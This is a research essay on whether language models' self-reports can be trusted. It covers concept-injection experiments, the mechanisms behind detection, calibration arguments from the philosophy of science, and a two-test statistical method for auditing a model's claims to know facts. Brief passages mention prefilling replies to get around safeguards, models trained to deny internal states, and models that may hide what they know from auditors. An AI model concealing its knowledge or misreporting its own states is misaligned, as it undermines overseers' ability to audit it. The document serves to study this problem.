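When the models named the wrong concept, they often said "apple". Of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong answers, 3,542 were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant words than the ones the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a mechanism with access to the content would have produced wrong guesses related to it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because their marking instructions counted close associates of the concept as correct, so most near misses were not included among the wrong answers.

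Their other evidence does not have this problem. In the main experiment, the injection continued while the model wrote its reply. In a further test on Qwen, they stopped it at the end of the question, so the model was no longer being steered towards the word as it answered. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at layers 50 to 90 the model mentioned the injected word far less often. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often the word appeared, so the idea that naming is a side effect of continued steering fits the later layers best.

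Timing also separates the two abilities. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and after about 43 when it was at layer 35, perhaps because the steering took time to overcome the model's usual guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably identify it. They compare this to a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people notice that something is going on in their minds and then make up the content.

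Some information about the concept does outlast the injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that injected a concept only during the first part of a conversation and then had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model identify it from a set. The model got "programming" right 99.7 percent of the time, but also chose it in 43 percent of trials with other concepts. The result for "love" is stronger evidence. The model identified it in only 38.9 percent of cases, but chose it about eight times as often when it had been injected as when it had not. The model showed little or no sign of recognizing "cats", "bread" and "death". Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of the steering can persist and affect a choice without the model having recognized them as such.

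### Could the "yes" be a side effect too?

Injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and found that it did not say yes more often. Small models can fail this check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how far injection pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes" on the question about injected thoughts and on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.999. A yes from that model is therefore not evidence of introspection, though according to the paper larger models may not have this problem.

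A question about breathing underwater is easy to answer, so it may not be a demanding enough control. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote prompts that closely followed the original but asked about impossible things. In one, a researcher claimed that on half the trials she could give the model the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it felt them. At a setting where Qwen performed well on the original question, it said yes to this one 29 percent of the time under injection. Another prompt asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, and the model said yes in 16.3 percent of its coherent replies. At the same layers, it said yes to the original question more often than to either of these, so the wording accounts for only part of the effect.

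In another control, they gave an injected Qwen a transcript of someone questioning another model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as it did about itself, which suggests that those reports were not introspective. At other layers it answered yes much more often about itself, and in an early version of their paper they took this gap as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the transcript prompt was also longer, and when they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it answered yes less often there too. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, many of the yes answers returned, though often not as many as when the short prompt was about Qwen itself. They are now less confident in the direct-access interpretation.

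If the model said yes only because the injected vector pushed it in a single agreeable direction, reversing the vector should push it towards "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, whose authors include Lindsey, tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3 percent of pairs, the model reported an injection both times. A single direction cannot explain those results, although the researchers found that one direction does account for a good part of the variation between concepts.

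Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, use a multiple-choice question instead of a yes-or-no one. Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens. They add a concept vector at one of them or change nothing, and the model has to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores the model assigns to its first output token, so the model can't infer the answer from its own earlier words, and they don't need a second model to interpret a reply.

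A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked would still have to guess among the ten positions, and would be right 10 percent of the time. The three models tested, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, were right on 44 to 66 percent of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so a large disturbance alone was not enough. Llama-3.1-8B, for which the yes-or-no question was useless, still identified the right position in 44 percent of trials.

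These scores are higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary runs. False alarms were also frequent with some labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of trials without an injection.

### Tracing the route from the injection to the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces a connection inside Gemma 3 between the disturbance and the answer that could be called noticing. After an injection, a very large number of internal features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, become slightly more active. Each responds to disturbances in a particular direction. Together they suppress a smaller set of features in later layers, called gates, which are most active when nothing unusual has happened and which push the model towards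 answering "No". Once the gates are suppressed, the model can report an injection.

The researchers tested this account by intervening on the gates. When they injected a concept but returned the most important gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied gate activity from an injected run into a run without any injection, the model reported an injected concept in up to 25.1 percent of trials. These results show that the gates help to cause the report. To test naming separately, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so that it only had to supply the word. Returning the gates to normal then lowered accuracy only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent, which fits the split between noticing and naming.

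Zou and colleagues found a similar division using a different method, which focused on attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3 to 4 percent of the total, influence whether it reports an injection at all. One or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different token, the models usually reported that token instead, though less consistently in Gemma. Returning the middle heads to normal suppressed the reports even when the later heads still carried the location. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* relied on a separately trained approximation of parts of the model and on a language model as judge. Zou and colleagues used neither, so those tools probably did not create the gating.

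The default "No" seems to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about as often without one as with one. OLMo-3.1-32B's developers published it at several stages of training, and its false alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers suspected that training also teaches assistants to deny having thoughts, as part of a wider habit of refusal. When they edited Gemma's activations to remove the direction associated with refusing requests, the model detected many more injections and raised a few false alarms.

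The last column of the table gives the chance that the model had received an injection when it said no, assuming half of all trials contain one.

| Model | Said yes after an injection | Said yes without one | Chance of an injection after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 0 of 30 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 0 of 50 | 41% |
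| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | about 40% | 42.3% | about 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B as an assistant, moderate strength | 10.8% | 0% | 47% |
| The same assistant with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 28% |

A "yes" from the ordinary assistant is good evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only very weak evidence against one. Lederman and Mahowald examined injection trials in which Qwen and Llama had answered no. In the middle layers, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" than in trials without an injection, but the late layers lowered its relative likelihood again. On ordinary questions with the answer no, injection instead made "yes" less likely. An auditor who believed the models' denials would therefore often be wrong.

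### Preferences learned in training

An injected thought lasts only as long as the experiment. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the researchers instead trained a model to have lasting preferences, without ever describing them to it. It learned to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, cares about the noise, the price and three other features of washing machines, each with a random weight. During training, the model saw only which machine he would pick. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to state the weights. The model could not guess random weights from common sense, or work them out from its earlier choices, because those were not in the conversation.

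Causal bypassing is a more serious worry here than with an injected thought, because training might have taught the model to choose well and to describe its choices correctly through separate mechanisms. To look for shared mechanisms, the researchers prepared 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair made good choices, but only one described them accurately. For each model, the researchers measured how much every part of its newly trained component contributed to choosing and to describing, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that described their choices accurately and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

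In the accurate models, describing and choosing both relied most on layer 38. The inaccurate models also relied most on layer 38 for describing, but on layer 49 for choosing. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference once training has stored it in layers early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for verbal description to use it. Another experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model that could not describe its preferences accurately after ordinary training did much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

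This method could in principle help with reports that nobody can check directly, because it compares two processes inside the model without relying on the report's content. The evidence for it is still limited. All the accurate models were built on a later checkpoint of the same training run, and all the inaccurate ones on an earlier checkpoint. The additional training could therefore explain the greater similarity, which would then have no necessary connection with accuracy.

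### Reports that follow the examples in the prompt

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (Konrad, 2026) reverses Lindsey's design by keeping the intervention the same and changing the prompt. Konrad first steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded how they answered introspective questions. Konrad then stopped steering the models and asked them to predict their answers under one of these interventions, such as joy. Some prompts included example answers from a different intervention, such as anger.

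The score for each report is its overlap in wording with the real anger answer minus its overlap with the real joy answer. A positive score means a report about joy more closely resembles the anger answer. Without examples, all three models scored slightly below zero, from −0.025 to −0.012. Misleading examples raised the scores to between +0.030 and +0.114. When the prompt correctly identified which intervention the examples came from, the scores were close to zero. When it falsely presented them as answers under the intervention in question, reports from two of the three models again shifted towards the wrong emotion.

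These shifts are small. When researchers actually steer a model towards joy, its answer scores between −0.75 and −0.96, and the misleading examples changed the score by at most about 14 percent of that distance. But Konrad's argument doesn't depend on their size. A mechanism that uses only the prompt, including the name of the intervention, could in principle produce the same reports as one that depends on the internal state. Accuracy under a single prompt can't distinguish between the two, so Konrad proposes checking whether a report stays the same when the examples change and the intervention does not.

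This objection is sound against experiments that name the intervention in the prompt, but weaker against concept injection, where the prompt doesn't indicate whether the current trial contains an injection. A mechanism that used only the prompt would produce a "yes" equally often with and without an injection. Also, the models that give the reports in Konrad's experiment are not in the state they describe, so they have nothing to detect. The experiment tests whether a model can predict how it would respond under an intervention, and a model might be poor at that but good at noticing an actual intervention.

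An auditor can still apply Konrad's check to concept injection by changing the prompt and keeping the injection the same. Lederman and Mahowald did something similar. In their standard prompt, the model replies "Ok" to the researcher's explanation. They replaced "Ok" with the injected concept, such as "Bread", so that the model appeared to have said it for no reason. When they made this change without an injection, the models still never reported one. With an injection, the change raised Qwen's rate of correctly naming the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. The prompt therefore affected what the models said the concept was more than whether they detected an injection.

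### From noticing a disturbance to reporting knowledge

Models don't encounter concept injection in ordinary use, so, as Lindsey acknowledges, they must have developed whatever they use to notice it for some other purpose. He also ran a more realistic experiment. People who use Claude through software can write the beginning of its reply, and some do so to get around its safeguards. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When he injected the bread vector before the forced word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intentional, sometimes with an invented explanation. Injecting the vector afterwards did not have this effect.

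The model's answer about its intention therefore depended on its activations before the word appeared, not only on the text. That makes the result more relevant to everyday self-reports than answers about injected thoughts are. It also shows that a report can depend on a real internal state and still include a made-up explanation.

Critics doubt that noticing an injection involves monitoring internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models had to say whether someone had altered the text, intervened on their "thoughts", or done neither. They could not reliably tell an altered text from an altered internal state. The paper concludes that models may detect injections through a general sensitivity to anything irregular. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal process and does not just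 translate it directly into words.

Lindsey's results suggest that some models can distinguish injected concepts from text, at least when the question prompts them to. He injected a word while a model was reading an unrelated sentence. The model could often name something related to the injected word when asked what word it was thinking about, and could still repeat the sentence exactly when asked to. All the Claude models he tested did this well above chance. He takes the result to show that the ability exists, but not how general it is, because small changes to the prompt could reduce it considerably.

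Even if critics accept all of this as introspection, detecting a disturbance is very different from recognizing what one knows. A model's report that it knows when someone was born is about a fact stored in its parameters, which may have no effect on its current activations until someone asks for the date. The injection experiments don't show that the mechanism for detecting disturbances can also find such a fact. Lindsey notes that models may use separate self-modelling circuits to answer questions about their knowledge, without introspecting on their activations. An experiment with "bread" vectors wouldn't show how accurate those answers are.

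### What a doubter still has to grant

A doubter does not have to assume that the model is honest, because the researchers check its reports against their own log of injections. They must still accept that the controls cover the ordinary ways an injection could make the model say yes. This is the most demanding premise, since one can always think of another side effect, but the evidence from inside the models makes it easier to accept. Someone who attributes the yeses to general agreeableness also has to explain why models can locate an injection among ten tokens, and why vectors pointing in opposite directions can both trigger a report.

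A doubter also has to accept how the researchers selected and marked the replies. They usually looked for the layers and injection strengths that worked best, and Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates only from coherent replies. These choices are reasonable for showing that a model can sometimes notice an injection, but they give a poor estimate of how often it would do so under other conditions. In most of these experiments, a language model also judged the replies. If the doubter objects to that, he can read the transcripts himself or rely on experiments that take the answer directly from the model's scores.

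Checking whether a model named the right concept also requires assuming that the vector stands for the word the researchers had in mind. Lindsey warns that his vectors may carry other meanings for the model. Checking whether the model detected a change doesn't require this assumption, because the log records that the researchers changed the activations, whatever the vector meant.

A doubter who trusts the log, the controls and the marking should accept that in some models, under some conditions, a report of an injection depends on the injection. He can still doubt that the same is true of the report "I know when he was born". To give him a comparable reason to believe that report, researchers would have to plant a fact in the model and check whether its claims to know depend on what they planted.

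## The modest position: calibrating reports against imperfect checks

Most auditors cannot plant facts in a model before they test it. They have its self-reports and a few other signs of what it knows, such as whether it gives the same answer to a reworded question, and any of these can be wrong. Defenders of the modest position think an auditor can still make progress. Every science began with imperfect instruments, and scientists have often used one fallible source to find the errors in another.

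### How thermometers overtook the hand

The best-known example is temperature. In *Inventing Temperature*, Chang (2004) examines how scientists tested the reliability of thermometers without relying on thermometers. The earliest instruments were thermoscopes. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* explains that a thermoscope shows only which of two things is hotter, while a thermometer also shows by how much.

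Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* retells Chang's account of how the first people to use thermoscopes compared them with their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew that touch could mislead them but had no reason to think that it usually did. Since the instrument agreed with touch in ordinary situations, they could extend some of their trust in touch to the instrument.

They also knew of situations in which touch fails. If someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then moves both to lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. It cannot be both if a thing cannot be in several incompatible states at once, an assumption Michel calls the principle of single value. Thermoscopes did not produce this contradiction. They did as well as touch where people had reason to trust touch and better where they had reason not to, so it was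 reasonable to prefer them, even though people had first accepted them because they agreed with touch.

Choosing between instruments took much longer. Michel lists some of the questions that Jean-André De Luc and Henri Victor Regnault had to settle in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including how mercury, alcohol and air thermometers compared, whether the type of glass mattered, and whether old Languedoc wine worked better than brandy. Regnault required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another in the same situation, and he favoured the air thermometer because it gave more consistent readings than the others. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Chang does not regard this as final proof, since Regnault could always have varied something else. At some point, researchers had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build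 on. In this process, which Chang calls epistemic iteration, researchers start from beliefs they cannot fully justify and use the results to correct those beliefs.

Regnault's requirement could rule out a bad instrument, but thermometers of one type might agree with each other and still be wrong. A model's self-reports can also be consistent but wrong.

### Goldman's question

Philosophers disagree about whether the same approach can work for minds. Goldman explains in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* that, on a traditional view, scientific evidence must come from methods that different investigators can use and that lead them to agree. Yet psychologists rely on people's reports of their own experiences, which nobody else can check by introspection.

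In a 2002 passage that Michel quotes, Goldman asks how anyone could validate reports of conscious experience. If researchers find a pattern of brain activity that accompanies these reports, it can help validate them only if it is itself an accurate sign of consciousness, and the researchers seem to need the reports to establish that. Pauen (2023) explains in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege* that Goldman considers introspection a reliable source but denies that anyone can validate it.

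In *Calibrating Introspection*, Spener (2015) looks for the missing evidence in what people can do. A birdwatcher focuses her binoculars by judging whether things look blurred to her. A diner chooses between a small and a large pizza partly by judging how hungry he feels. Spener proposes that we can reasonably treat introspective judgements as knowledge when doing so helps explain why someone has abilities like these. If the birdwatcher were usually wrong about how things looked to her, it would be hard to explain how she could focus binoculars this way.

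People constantly find out whether such abilities have worked. Spener compares this to a voice that predicts every morning whether the bus will be late. After several months of correct predictions, it would be reasonable to trust the voice, even on a morning when a radio report contradicted it. People can also be wrong about their abilities, and Spener cites research showing that they overestimate the reliability of eyewitness testimony. She therefore expects psychologists to correct our everyday view of what we can do, and with it our view of what we can introspect.

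Her approach also helps determine how detailed a report can be and still be trustworthy. Diners often leave a bite or want a little more, so their ability to order food supports judgements such as "very hungry" but not exact degrees of hunger. Similarly, the ability to focus binoculars supports judgements about blur, but not a theory about how much of the visual field is clear.

An auditor could apply Spener's argument to a model that can search the web but has a reason to avoid unnecessary searches. Suppose the model usually searches when it lacks the answer and usually answers correctly when it doesn't search. Some sensitivity to what it knows would help explain this ability. That would support coarse reports such as "I need to look this up", but not "I'm 73 percent sure". The argument's weakness is that the model's reports may be unrelated to this ability. For example, the model might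 search whenever a name looks rare, while a different process produces its reports about what it knows. To use the argument, the auditor would have to show that the same information guides both the searches and the reports.

### Why a check need not be a gold standard

Michel thinks Goldman's question mistakenly assumes that researchers can only calibrate a measure against another they know to be accurate. He considers a typical experiment in which a shape flashes on a screen and something else quickly covers it. The participant says whether the shape was a square or a diamond, and then whether she saw it or guessed. Her answers to the first question show how well she can tell the shapes apart, and her answers to the second are introspective reports.

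Both sets of answers are initially plausible but imperfect guides to what she consciously saw. People are generally more likely to be conscious of something the better they can see it, and they can usually tell whether they are conscious of it. To show that even the first principle has some value, Michel imagines a large picture of a squirrel shown for three seconds at a time. Whether someone can detect the squirrel is surely a better indication that she is conscious of it than how fast her fingernails grow.

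If a way of collecting reports agrees with the participants' performance in clear cases like this, that is some reason to trust it. But performance can also turn out to be less accurate than reports. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can locate and even identify things that they deny seeing. Since people can usually tell what they see, Michel takes this as a reason to doubt that performance accurately measures consciousness in these cases. He concludes that reports could eventually prove more accurate than the measure first used to check them, as thermometers proved more accurate than touch. He does not claim that this has happened yet.

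Repetition reduces some kinds of error more than others. A participant who occasionally presses the wrong button will err in both directions, so those errors largely cancel out over a couple of thousand trials. A participant who hesitates to say "seen" will make the same error throughout. Michel compares averaging over participants to measuring a table with several rulers, each slightly wrong in its own way. Averaging the measurements improves accuracy only if the rulers are not all wrong in the same direction.

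Researchers can also calibrate a procedure without a second measure, by working out how a suspected bias would change the results. In a 2010 experiment by Fleming and Dolan, participants decided whether a string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50 pence that they were right. The size of the bet was meant to show how well they had seen the letters, but people who hate losing money might bet low even when fairly sure. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal bettor and a loss-averse bettor would behave, and the participants closely matched the loss-averse one. Other researchers later designed bets without losses.

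An auditor might suspect that a model is just copying human hedging. If she is right, the model should hedge about obscure composers' dates even when it knows them, and sound sure about famous composers' dates even when it doesn't. She can check this against the model's actual reports if she has some way to find out which dates it knows.

### Primacy and arbitrariness

McKilliam, in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel's conclusion but doubts that his argument would persuade a sceptic. The first difficulty is what McKilliam calls the primacy worry. We believe that people who can see something well are probably conscious of it, arguably because we have noticed this in our own case, by introspection. If so, the performance measure gets its credibility from introspection, and it is unclear how it could show that introspection was wrong. The example with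 the bowls of water does not help, because the sensations from the two hands conflict, which reveals the error without a thermometer. There is no such conflict in the reports of people with blindsight, who consistently deny seeing anything.

The second worry is arbitrariness. McKilliam borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock in which two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining. With nothing else to go on, one should believe neither. Similarly, when reports conflict with behaviour, preferring either may be arbitrary, and McKilliam notes that researchers tend to prefer whichever fits their own theory of consciousness. Elizabeth Irvine draws far more pessimistic conclusions from such conflicts than McKilliam does.

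He answers both worries by changing the example. Suppose one bucket of water feels cold and a second feels considerably warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The sensations do not contradict each other, since two buckets can differ in temperature. If touch and thermometers responded to different things, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that they usually agree. If this reading were faulty, it should be possible to find out what went wrong. If nobody can find a fault, the best explanation is that the sensation was wrong. This reasoning is called inference to the best explanation, and it allows a measure to overrule a particular sensation even though people first accepted the measure because of their sensations.

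To apply this to the mind, researchers first treat introspective reports as a fallible guide. They look for behaviour and bodily responses that accompany the reports, where the best explanation is that one underlying process produces them all. When a report conflicts with these other signs, they use the whole group to decide what to believe.

McKilliam's main example is mental imagery. Most people say that imagining their house is a little like seeing it, but some say that they have no such images, a condition called aphantasia. When researchers show a different pattern to each eye, people see the patterns alternately. Imagining one pattern beforehand makes people more likely to see it first, but it has almost no such effect on those who report no imagery. These people also have weaker skin responses to frightening stories, though not to frightening pictures, and their pupils do not respond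 to the brightness of things they imagine. The evidence isn't uniform, however. In another study, people with low imagery scores took longer to rotate an object mentally the further they had to turn it, as other people do.

Suppose someone reports vivid images but has none of these three responses. McKilliam thinks that researchers who can find no fault in the experiments should eventually conclude that the person is mistaken. It is harder to judge someone who denies having images but shows all three responses, because that person may be mistaken or may have unconscious imagery. Researchers would need to find out whether there is a separate group of people with unconscious imagery, and whether this person has the other features of that group.

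Anton's syndrome shows that a conflict between people's reports and other evidence can sometimes be resolved. Patients with this rare condition are blind but insist that they can see. As Pauen describes, they say that the doctor is wearing a tie when he isn't, and put out their right hand when he offers his left. Scans show severe damage to the visual cortex, and there is also evidence about why people with this damage would make up experiences. Together, these findings explain both why the patients are blind and why they deny it, so no single finding has to be more trustworthy than the patients' reports.

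Pauen also explains how a measure can become more accurate than the source that first supported it. A thermometer's glass expands with heat, which slightly distorts the reading. To correct for this, scientists can measure the glass's expansion between two extreme temperatures and work out the values in between. Even a crude thermometer can identify those extremes well enough, so its errors do not limit the accuracy of the corrected instrument.

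These replies work well for the modest aim, but they would not satisfy a determined doubter, because choosing the "best explanation" takes judgement and the doubter may judge differently. The replies also require several kinds of evidence. An auditor who has only a model's report and one conflicting test result still cannot tell which to trust.

### What is easier with a language model

The primacy worry mostly disappears when the question is what a model knows. When an auditor tests whether a model can give the right birth year, she uses an idea of knowledge that she had before she consulted the model, so her check does not get its credibility from the model's self-reports. The worry returns if she builds a check from those reports. For example, a probe (a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activations) may reproduce the model's mistakes if researchers train it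 to predict when the model will say "I know".

Privacy is also less of an obstacle. McKilliam points out that two people may report different imagery because their minds differ. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so researchers can rule out that explanation by asking identical copies the same questions. With an open model, they can also examine the same activations and check whether their findings agree. They still have to decide what those activations mean. This is an example of what Michel, in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, calls the problem of coordination, which is how to know whether a procedure measures what it is supposed to.

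Researchers can also do more to settle conflicts between report and behaviour in models than in people. An auditor can return a model to the moment before a question and ask it again with one word changed, as often as she likes, which a psychologist cannot do with a human participant. She may also be able to change the model's internal activity. When the model's report and behaviour disagree, she can look for a change that affects one but not the other, which gives her more evidence than the disagreement alone.

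But a model is harder to test than a person in two ways. Psychologists can average over many participants whose biases may differ, while a thousand runs of one model all share that model's biases. Testing other models may not help much if they learned from similar text. The participants in Michel's experiments also had no obvious reason to conceal what they saw, but training can give a model a tendency to hide what it knows, which may affect its behaviour as well as its reports.

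### Two tests and no answer key

Statisticians have turned the informal idea that one imperfect measure can correct another into methods for calculating error rates. Doctors often need these methods because the only certain way to diagnose a disease may be too expensive or dangerous. *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, a review by Walter and Irwig, explains that under certain conditions a test's accuracy can be estimated without a definitive diagnosis. It also mentions a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. The review adds that assuming one of the available methods makes no errors, for instance that a senior clinician is always right, biases the estimates for all the others.

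Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to avoid that assumption by giving two tests to two groups with different rates of the disease. An audit might use the following tests.

- The self-report test asks the model whether it knows a composer's birth year. The result is yes if it claims to know.
- The behavioural test asks for the year in several different wordings. The result is yes if the model gives the same year every time.

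The auditor applies both tests to one set of questions about well-known composers and another about obscure ones. She has no reference book. She wants to find each test's sensitivity (the share of known years that get a yes) and specificity (the share of unknown years that get a no), as well as the base rate in each set (the share of years that the model knows).

Call the base rates *k*₁ and *k*₂. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the self-report and *f* its false-yes rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. Let *t* and *g* be the same quantities for the behavioural test. In each set, the auditor can count how often the self-report is yes (*x*), how often the behavioural test is yes (*y*), and how often both are (*z*). If the method's assumptions hold, then in the first set:

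- *x*₁ = *k*₁*s* + (1 − *k*₁)*f*
- *y*₁ = *k*₁*t* + (1 − *k*₁)*g*
- *z*₁ = *k*₁*st* + (1 − *k*₁)*fg*

The same equations hold for the second set, with *k*₂ in place of *k*₁. One set alone gives three equations with five unknowns. The second set adds three equations but only one new unknown, for a total of six equations and six unknowns.

The method depends on three assumptions.

- **Independent errors.** Among the years the model knows, a wrong result on one test does not make a wrong result on the other more or less likely. The same is true among the years it does not know. This is why the third equation can multiply the two rates.
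- **Equal accuracy in both sets.** Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity for obscure composers as for famous ones.
- **Different base rates.** The model knows a larger share of one set than of the other.

The solution uses an intermediate quantity, *D*:

- *D*² = (*x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁ + *z*₁ − *z*₂)² − 4(*x*₁ − *x*₂)(*z*₁*y*₂ − *z*₂*y*₁)
- *k*₁ = ½ + [*x*₁(*y*₁ − *y*₂) + *y*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *z*₂ − *z*₁] / 2*D*
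- *k*₂ = ½ + [*x*₂(*y*₁ − *y*₂) + *y*₂(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *z*₂ − *z*₁] / 2*D*
- *f* = (*x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₁ + *D*) / 2(*y*₂ − *y*₁)
- *g* = (*x*₂*y*₁ − *x*₁*y*₂ + *z*₂ − *z*₁ + *D*) / 2(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

The sensitivities then follow from the first two equations: *s* = [*x*₁ − (1 − *k*₁)*f*] / *k*₁ and *t* = [*y*₁ − (1 − *k*₁)*g*] / *k*₁.

### An example

Suppose the model knows 80 percent of the years in the first set and 20 percent in the second. Its self-reports have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the behavioural test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The auditor knows none of this. Leaving aside chance variation, she sees only these results:

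| | Well-known composers | Obscure composers |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests yes | 58.2% | 16.8% |
| Only the self-report yes | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Only the behavioural test yes | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Both tests no | 14.2% | 50.8% |

The first figure adds the cases where both tests correctly give a yes (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 57.6 percent) to those where both wrongly do (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6 percent).

The self-reports have a true sensitivity of 0.9 and a true specificity of 0.7 for both sets of composers. If she used the behavioural test as an answer key, she would calculate a sensitivity of 0.88 for the well-known composers but a specificity of only 0.42, because many of the claims to know that the test marked as false would be true. For the obscure composers, she would calculate 0.70 and 0.67.

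Hui and Walter's formulas avoid this. From the table, *x*₁ = 0.78, *y*₁ = 0.66 and *z*₁ = 0.582, while *x*₂ = 0.42, *y*₂ = 0.24 and *z*₂ = 0.168. Then *D*² = 0.324² − 4 × 0.36 × 0.0288 = 0.063504, so *D* is 0.252 or −0.252. With the positive value, *k*₁ = ½ + 0.1512/0.504 = 0.8 and *k*₂ = 0.2. The false-yes rates are *f* = −0.252/−0.84 = 0.3 and *g* = −0.072/−0.72 = 0.1. The sensitivities are 0.9 and 0.8, so the auditor has recovered all six values without looking up any birth years.

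The information comes partly from how often the two tests agree. If their results were unrelated, both would be yes for 0.78 × 0.66 = 51.5 percent of the well-known composers, but both are yes for 58.2 percent. Since the method assumes that the tests do not share errors, the extra agreement must arise because both respond to whether the model knows the year. The rest of the information comes from the differences between the two sets.

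Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 people at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but these patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second group, and confirmed cases cannot show how often the tests give false positives.

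### The mirrored solution

The negative value of *D* gives a second solution that fits the table equally well. In this solution, the model knows 20 percent of the years for well-known composers and 80 percent for obscure ones. Its self-reports have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.1, and the behavioural test has a sensitivity of 0.1 and a specificity of 0.2, so both are worse than chance. The model usually denies knowing the years it knows and answers questions about them inconsistently, while it usually claims to know the years it doesn't know and answers questions about those consistently.

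More questions of the same kind will never rule this out, because the two solutions predict the same frequencies. Hui and Walter choose between them by assuming that the established test has some practical value, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. That is a very mild assumption for a model with no reason to mislead anyone about composers. Someone who suspects that the model systematically misrepresents what it knows need not accept it, but looking up a few dozen birth years would show which solution was right.

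*D* equals (*k*₁ − *k*₂)(*s* − *f*)(*t* − *g*), so if the two sets have the same base rate, or if either test does no better than chance, *D* is zero and the formulas have no unique solution. If *D* is close to zero, small chance variations in the counts can greatly change the estimates.

Estimates can also be misleading when accuracy differs between the sets of questions. Suppose the specificity of the self-reports drops from 0.7 to 0.6 for obscure composers, and everything else stays the same. The formulas then estimate the specificity at 0.59, which is too low for either set. This is a real risk, because a model could easily overstate its knowledge of some subjects and understate its knowledge of others. A third set of questions would help to detect the problem, because it would add three frequencies but only one unknown, leaving the auditor with more frequencies than unknowns.

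### Errors that both tests share

The assumption of independent errors is the hardest to justify. Suppose the model learned the wrong birth year for a composer from a popular website. It will say it knows the year, and it will give the same wrong answer however the auditor words the question. Both tests will wrongly indicate that the model knows the year, for the same reason.

Suppose each test is as accurate as in the example, but some of the two tests' errors coincide. Both tests now wrongly give a yes for 7.6 percent of the unknown years, up from 3 percent, and both miss 6.6 percent of the known years, up from 2 percent. Both then give a yes for 62.8 percent of the well-known composers and 21.4 percent of the obscure ones. The formulas treat this extra agreement as evidence of accuracy.

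| | True value | Mirrored solution | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known years, well-known composers | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Known years, obscure composers | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| Self-report sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Self-report specificity | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Behavioural test sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
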